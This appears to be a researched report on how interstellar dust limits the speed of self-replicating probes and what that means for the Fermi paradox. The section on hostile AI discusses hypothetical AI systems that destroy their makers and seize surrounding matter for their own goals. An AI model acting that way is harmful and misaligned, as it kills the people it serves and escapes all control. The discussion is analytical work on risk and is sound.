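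Intact grains are much too heavy for their charge to be deflected, so they have to be broken up first. Hoang and colleagues calculated that even a strongly charged craft could not push a grain aside electrically, because the grain would hit the craft before it got close enough to be turned back. Centauri Dreams' *Lasers* (2012) describes layers of graphene, sheets of carbon one atom thick, which would ionise grains ahead of a ship so that a magnetic field could deflect the remains. This combines the foil and the magnet, and the foil could fly closer to the ship because the magnet would help spread the debris.

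According to the same article, Project Daedalus, a 1970s design for an uncrewed starship, had a beryllium shield, and its designer Alan Bond proposed releasing a cloud of dust ahead of the ship to vaporise larger particles. A cloud suits a flight of a few decades, but over billions of years it would drift away. Even at a millimetre per second, the dust would move 500 metres in six days (own calculation). A small probe couldn't carry enough dust to keep replacing the cloud.

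Sandberg has claimed more for shielding than any of these sources demonstrate. He told MIRI in 2014 that an informal analysis suggested shields could be more than good enough for interstellar travel, if engineers can build structures with atomic precision. He had not published the analysis, so nobody else can check which grains or speeds it covered. The estimates for foils and graphite make his claim plausible between galaxies, but they support it much less inside a galaxy, where dust and gas are far denser.

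### Heavy probes and numerous ones

Sandberg's later report, *Space races*, replaces the fixed limit of 800 kilojoules with one that grows with the probe. No probe can survive an impact that breaks all its chemical bonds. If k is the bond energy per kilogram, m the mass of the probe and m_dust the mass of the grain, this gives a top speed of

γ = 1 + km / (m_dust c²)

For diamond, k is about 66 megajoules per kilogram, which Sandberg considers close to the maximum for ordinary matter. His example is a grain of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ kg, about a tenth of a millimetre across. The table applies his formula to the probes in "Eternity in Six Hours" (own calculations).

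| Probe | Mass | Energy to break all bonds | Top speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator alone | 30 g | 2 megajoules | 13% |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 66 megajoules | 63% |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 330 megajoules | 91% |
| Fusion | 15 t | 990 gigajoules | no practical limit |

By this standard, neither of the probes designed for 99% of light speed could survive hitting such a grain. Under the paper's assumptions about dust, however, fewer than 1% of probes with a front of 1 cm² would hit a grain that heavy on the longest trip (own calculation). The limit matters much more within a galaxy, where Sandberg thinks grains of this size may be a common hazard.

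The formula also overestimates how much energy a probe can survive, because a machine stops working long before all its bonds break, so Sandberg plots a second limit at a tenth of the energy. If a five-kilogram probe could absorb that much, it would take about 1.2 launches per distant galaxy at 99% of light speed, or about five with ten times as much dust. A one-kilogram probe would take 1.8 and 360 launches, respectively (own calculations). Even a tenth is optimistic for conventional machinery, since the five-kilogram probe would have to absorb the energy of 8 kg of TNT. The assumption is less extreme for a needle-shaped probe, where most of the debris leaves through the sides.

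Extra mass helps most when the front stays the same size. If the probe gets longer and the energy it can absorb rises with its mass, a probe ten times heavier meets about a seventh as many grains that could destroy it. If it keeps its proportions instead, the front grows and the number falls by only a third (own calculations). The dust's sideways drift still limits the length. A commenter in the forum thread *Why smaller probes end up more vulnerable to collisions?* proposed a probe 10 cm wide and 1.5 km long, assuming that dust drifts at 20 km/s. If dust drifts at 300 km/s, a needle 1 cm wide travelling at 99% of light speed could be about 70 metres long before the drift becomes a problem (own calculation).

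Lighter probes carry less armour, but the same material makes more of them. Sandberg found that the best plan is close to one of two extremes. On a fairly safe route, a few probes are enough, and each can be large. On a dangerous route, the required number grows exponentially, so it is best to make the probes as small and numerous as possible. Gas limits how far this can go, because even the smallest probe must survive the stream of gas that hits it.

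The 500-ton replicator is an extreme case of the first plan. On the longest trip at half the speed of light, it would have about a one in ten chance of meeting a grain that could destroy it, if it could withstand a tenth of its bond energy (own calculation). Armstrong and Sandberg's two launches per galaxy are therefore defensible in this case, if the replicator can keep repairing the craters from roughly 37,000 smaller hits.

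The probe can drop its shield just before braking, when nearly all of the journey is over. This avoids a large increase in launch mass, because the antimatter design needs about 170 kg of probe for every kilogram it brings to a stop. The shield then requires only the energy to launch it. By the paper's figures for its one-kilogram probe, adding a kilogram of disposable armour to every probe in the fastest fleet would lengthen the launch by 24 minutes.

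## What a dust limit changes for the Fermi paradox and for expansion by AI

"Eternity in Six Hours" uses its fleet mainly to argue that if humans could send probes to every reachable galaxy, an older alien civilisation could have done the same, and its probes would have had plenty of time to get here. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that 75% of the Milky Way's stars that could host complex life are older than the Sun, so a head start of a few billion years is plausible. They ran their travel equations backwards to count the galaxies from which a probe could have reached us by now.

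| Launched | Speed 50% of light | Speed 80% of light | Speed 99% of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

The counts for slower probes are somewhat too high. The equations start from today, so they use the speed at which a probe would pass us now, which is lower than its launch speed. For probes launched at half the speed of light, the 2.57 million galaxies fall to about 1.8 million, and the 76.9 million to about 31 million (own calculations). Probes could therefore still have reached us from millions of galaxies, but none came.

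### The answers that become harder to believe

If probes could have come from 2.57 million galaxies and none did, expanding civilisations probably arise in fewer than about one galaxy in a million (own calculation). They would not need to be nearly so rare to explain an absence of probes from our own galaxy alone, because a single galaxy might happen to have no other intelligent life even if such life were merely uncommon.

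The explanation that every civilisation chooses not to expand also becomes less plausible, because a single group in a single galaxy could launch the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that some groups would want to settle the universe and others to escape from a dominant power, which might then send "police probes" ahead to stop them. They add that a civilisation might want insurance against disaster, or fear that somebody else would take the galaxies first. But direct travel makes restraint easier in one respect, because a culture that spreads in only two or three steps has fewer chances to drift from its original values.

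For extinction to explain the Fermi paradox, it would have to strike every civilisation before its first launch. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could complete its launches a few decades after acquiring dangerous technologies, and that some would settle their own solar system before developing the riskiest ones. Their argument does little to rule out the idea that aliens are already here and keeping quiet, because one early civilisation could have set that policy for all its probes.

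"Eternity in Six Hours" also leaves open the possibility of a technology ceiling. It may be impossible to accelerate large objects to high speed, send them reliably over long distances, or keep them working for long enough. To explain the Fermi paradox, such a limit would have to apply to any technology that any species invents. Dust is a good candidate in that respect because every species' probes would encounter it, whether or not the species coordinate. However, it would have to stop slow probes as well as fast ones.

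### Slower, confined or stopped

A single probe at 99% of light speed covers 1,194 megaparsecs (million parsecs) on average. With about 0.013 bright galaxies per cubic megaparsec, that puts roughly 93 million of them within reach. Ten times as much dust would reduce that number to 93,000, and a hundred times as much to 93. These figures are this report's own calculations and ignore cosmic expansion. They are not hard limits, since launching forty probes at each target multiplies the range by 3.7 and the number of reachable galaxies by fifty.

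If the paper underestimates the dust density a hundredfold, most of the force it adds to the Fermi paradox would be lost if every probe had to fly at 99% of light speed, but very little would be lost at half the speed of light. At that lower speed, about four launches per galaxy would still cover all 2.57 million galaxies in the table with a hundred times the dust, provided the probes are as slim as the paper assumes (own calculation).

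The astronomer David Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works out what slower expansion costs the argument. His model has a rate λ at which each galaxy produces a self-spreading technology, a speed u at which it spreads, and a start time t_s before which nobody can begin. With n galaxies per unit of comoving volume, the share of galaxies filled by time t is

f = 1 − exp[−λ(t − t_s) − (4π/3)nλ ∫ χ³ dt′]

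where the integral runs over all starting times t′ from t_s to t, and χ is the comoving distance that a wave starting at t′ has covered. The first term in the exponent covers galaxies that produce the technology themselves, and the second covers those that a wave reaches from outside.

Since χ is proportional to u, the second term grows with λu³. A tenfold drop in speed therefore requires a thousandfold rise in λ to fill the same share of the universe. If waves can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, filling half the universe by today requires one galaxy in a billion to have started a wave near light speed, or one in a million at a tenth of light speed. If waves cannot start until 7.3 billion years, the requirement at a tenth of light speed is one galaxy in 240,000. Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many starts (own calculation).

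In this case, dust only slows expansion. That makes the Fermi paradox less severe, but one civilisation per million galaxies is still very few. Kipping's waves keep a constant speed, so the probes would have to stop, rebuild and relaunch along the way. He doesn't model the engineering.

Dust could hardly confine a civilisation to its own galaxy or cluster if its probes travel at a tenth of light speed. Bright galaxies are about 4 million parsecs apart on average. To destroy a typical probe within that distance, under the paper's assumptions about its size and strength, dust would have to make up more than a quarter of all ordinary matter, even if every grain were just heavy enough to be dangerous (own calculation). Dust is mostly made of elements heavier than helium, which account for at most a couple of percent of ordinary matter.

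Braking is also much easier at this speed. By the paper's rocket equation, a 30-gram replicator would need a fission probe of only about 380 grams, which fits behind a frontal area of one square centimetre (own calculation). This calculation does not show whether anyone could build a fission rocket that small.

Even if something confined probes to one galaxy, an older argument would still apply within it. In 1975, Michael Hart argued that aliens are not here and therefore do not exist, at least in our galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports his estimate that ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could spread through the Milky Way in as little as 650,000 years, and within 2 million at most. Frank Tipler added self-replicating machines to the argument in 1980, so a civilisation would have to build only the first probe. According to *The Fermi Paradox is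 Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Hart had mentioned robots in a single sentence, and Tipler concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

The Hart–Tipler argument needs only slow probes and short trips. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed through the dust near the Sun would get about 700 parsecs on average before a collision destroyed it, so it would fail on only about 0.3% of two-parsec hops to a neighbouring star (own calculation). If dust confined civilisations to their own galaxies, rarity would more easily explain the silence, since the Milky Way could be empty even if other galaxies were not. But any civilisation that did arise here should still have filled it.

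Dust would defeat Hart and Tipler's argument only if it stopped interstellar travel altogether. Voyager 1 is evidence against that. It has been flying through interstellar gas and dust since 2012 at about 17 km/s. At that speed, crossing the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way would take about 1.8 billion years (own calculation), and the galaxy is several times older than that. Dust alone doesn't prevent such a journey, though machines may well wear out on the way.

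### Seeing an expansion before it arrives

Slower probes would also give us more warning, because light from the start of an expansion always reaches us before the probes do. If the expansion starts a billion light years away, the light arrives about 10 million years ahead of probes travelling at 99% of light speed, and a billion years ahead of probes at 50%. Of the expansions we could in principle see by now, the share whose probes have not yet reached us is 1 − (v/c)³. That is 3% at 99% of light speed, 27% at 90%, 70% at two thirds and 88% at half (own calculations, ignoring cosmic expansion).

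A dust limit on speed therefore means that fewer aliens could have reached us, but that we should be able to see more of those who haven't. How much this matters depends on how conspicuous they are. Armstrong and Sandberg think we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and that a civilisation could take over the universe discreetly with little extra effort.

The 2018 forum post *Weird question*, signed "Paul", asked whether we would notice a civilisation halfway across the observable universe that used a galaxy's resources to attract our attention. In the discussion, a participant who appears to be Paul agreed that the question would be moot if colonisation were certain to proceed at more than 90% of light speed. Because unexpected difficulties were likely, this participant suggested assigning, for example, a 10% probability to speeds below two thirds of light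 speed and 30% to speeds below 90%. Sandberg, the participant added, had privately made similar guesses.

Armstrong replied that his method had a huge margin, since launching ten thousand times more probes would be very doable, but he made an exception for dust. That exception is important because, on the longest trips at 99% of light speed, ten thousand times more launches would make up for less than four times as much dust by the paper's formula, or about ten times as much if the formula allows for cosmic expansion (own calculations). The other participant came to think that slow colonisation was fairly unlikely, but still rejected more than 90% confidence that colonisation would happen at over 90% of light speed.

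Expansion speed is central to the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. In this model, some civilisations expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Hanson and his colleagues infer a high speed from our empty sky, because we should see the transformed regions if expansion were much slower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed this idea in the title of a blog post, *Once we can see them, it's too late*. Moore (2022), in a review of the group's paper *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, considers it a significant advance on the Fermi paradox.

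But we would also see an empty sky if there were no grabby aliens, so it can't establish their speed unless we already have reason to believe they exist. If dust limited probes to half the speed of light, the model would fit our sky less well, and rarity would become the better explanation. Another weakness, which Kipping notes, is that the model assumes intelligence requires a series of very improbable evolutionary steps, an assumption other researchers dispute.

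We could only have evolved in a place that no wave had reached, so our existence alone doesn't show that most of the universe is empty. Kipping considers the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to λ, and only in unfilled regions, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k reflects how far the waves have spread. The number is greatest at the λ for which waves have filled about 63% of the universe. Since k grows with the cube of the speed, halving the speed raises this λ eightfold (own calculation). Under the self-indication assumption, a dust limit would therefore be a reason to expect more civilisations. Kipping stresses that there is no agreed theory for this kind of reasoning.

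### Hostile AI as an explanation of the silence

In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI interviewed Sandberg about the paper and asked how hard it would be for a civilisation with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as humans in all areas, to colonise the stars. Sandberg thought that settling most of the Milky Way would be straightforward given the paper's assumptions, but that demonstrating this would take much more design work. He also thought the mining and building might not need AGI, since many animals build elaborate structures and navigate without much general intelligence. A more capable AI could design better shields, but its probes would still encounter the same amount of dust.

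Gregory Lewis argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) that hostile AI doesn't explain the silence. The Great Filter is Hanson's term for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming an expanding civilisation. If most of it lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. Hostile AI might do that, but an AI that destroyed its makers and then used the surrounding matter for its own goals would itself be an expanding civilisation, so we should see it or already be dead. Lewis took the idea from Hanson's remark that the disaster can't be a hostile superintelligence "because that should be visible".

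Lewis concludes that two common beliefs, that the filter lies ahead and that hostile AI is the main danger, are evidence against each other. Someone who thinks hostile AI is the main danger should therefore expect the filter to be mostly behind us. This doesn't make AI safe, because intelligent life could be extremely rare and still usually lose control of its machines.

One objection is that a hostile AI might have no use for anything beyond its own planet. That could explain some silent civilisations, but it could explain all of them only if nearly every such AI had no interest in expanding. Even an AI that only wanted to protect itself would have a reason to send probes, in case someone else sent theirs first.

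A dust limit would restrain even an ambitious AI, but it answers Lewis's argument at most partly. If dust only slows expansion, the argument still holds, and the "visible" part of it gets stronger. If dust confines AIs to their own galaxies, hostile AI could explain why nobody has arrived from elsewhere, but not why the Milky Way is untouched.

If dust stopped all interstellar travel, a hostile AI could destroy its makers and remain around one star, where we would probably not notice it. But civilisations that survived couldn't travel to other stars either. Dust would then explain the silence without a filter, and the silence would no longer be evidence for or against hostile AI. So a strong enough dust limit would remove Lewis's objection without giving any reason to think that AI destroys civilisations.

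Near-light-speed expansion is a more serious problem for the claim that hostile AI should be visible, because we would see little of it before it reached us. Lewis also argues that an AI that started early enough and close enough would already have reached us, and that point still applies.

### If machines cannot copy themselves

Some objections would apply even if space contained no dust. One reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that nobody knows whether a real device could survive the trip and keep copying itself. Another saw no return on investment in sending one-way probes. Kipping's arithmetic answers the objection about investment, since one exception among a million galaxies is enough, but not the one about engineering, because a physical limit would allow no exceptions.

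Kowald (2016) proposes such a limit in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*. No machine copies itself perfectly, and he argues that with finite resources and lifespans, the best probe design always leads to a runaway build-up of errors. Many civilisations might then exist, each with a small sphere of probes around it. Direct travel reduces this problem because it needs only two or three generations of probes, but each arrival still requires a lot of local copying. Growing from 30 grams to a million tons of machinery takes 35 doublings (own calculation), so the replicator would need a reliable master copy to check against. In the 2018 exchange, Armstrong suggested sending ten thousand small probes alongside the payload as backups of its data.

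Peter Marinko (2026), a metallurgist, doubts in *What the Comments Taught Me* that a probe could make all of its own parts. Marinko calls the parts it can't make "vitamins". If a factory has to carry them, the number of generations it can produce is its stock divided by what each copy needs. This would severely limit a 30-gram replicator. If each copy needed one milligram of vitamins, even a replicator made entirely of vitamins could produce only 30,000 copies, which together weigh less than a ton (own calculation).

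A reader suggested starting with crude tools and using them to build better ones, as humans did. Marinko replied that a factory able to copy 99% of itself still stops when the last 1% runs out. He considers computer chips the hardest part. The engineer Alex Ellery, however, has argued that self-replicating probes are imminent. He cites electric motors that his group has 3D-printed and a possible way to print neural network circuits.

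Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram estimate for a replicator on living things, which copy themselves. Marinko replies that life does this by tolerating errors, discarding most of its offspring and taking a very long time, whereas a probe has to build specific machines to precise tolerances. This is a good reason to doubt that we can infer much about a replicator's weight from an acorn's. It doesn't rule out engineered organisms that build the precise machinery later, which Armstrong and Sandberg explicitly allow.

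Marinko also plans to compare a slow probe, which would have to survive fifty thousand years of ageing, with one travelling at a tenth of light speed, which would have to survive the interstellar gas and dust. On intergalactic trips, ageing would be a problem for the faster probe too, because it would take about 140 million years to cross the average gap between bright galaxies (own calculation). The probe must still be able to build a factory when it arrives.
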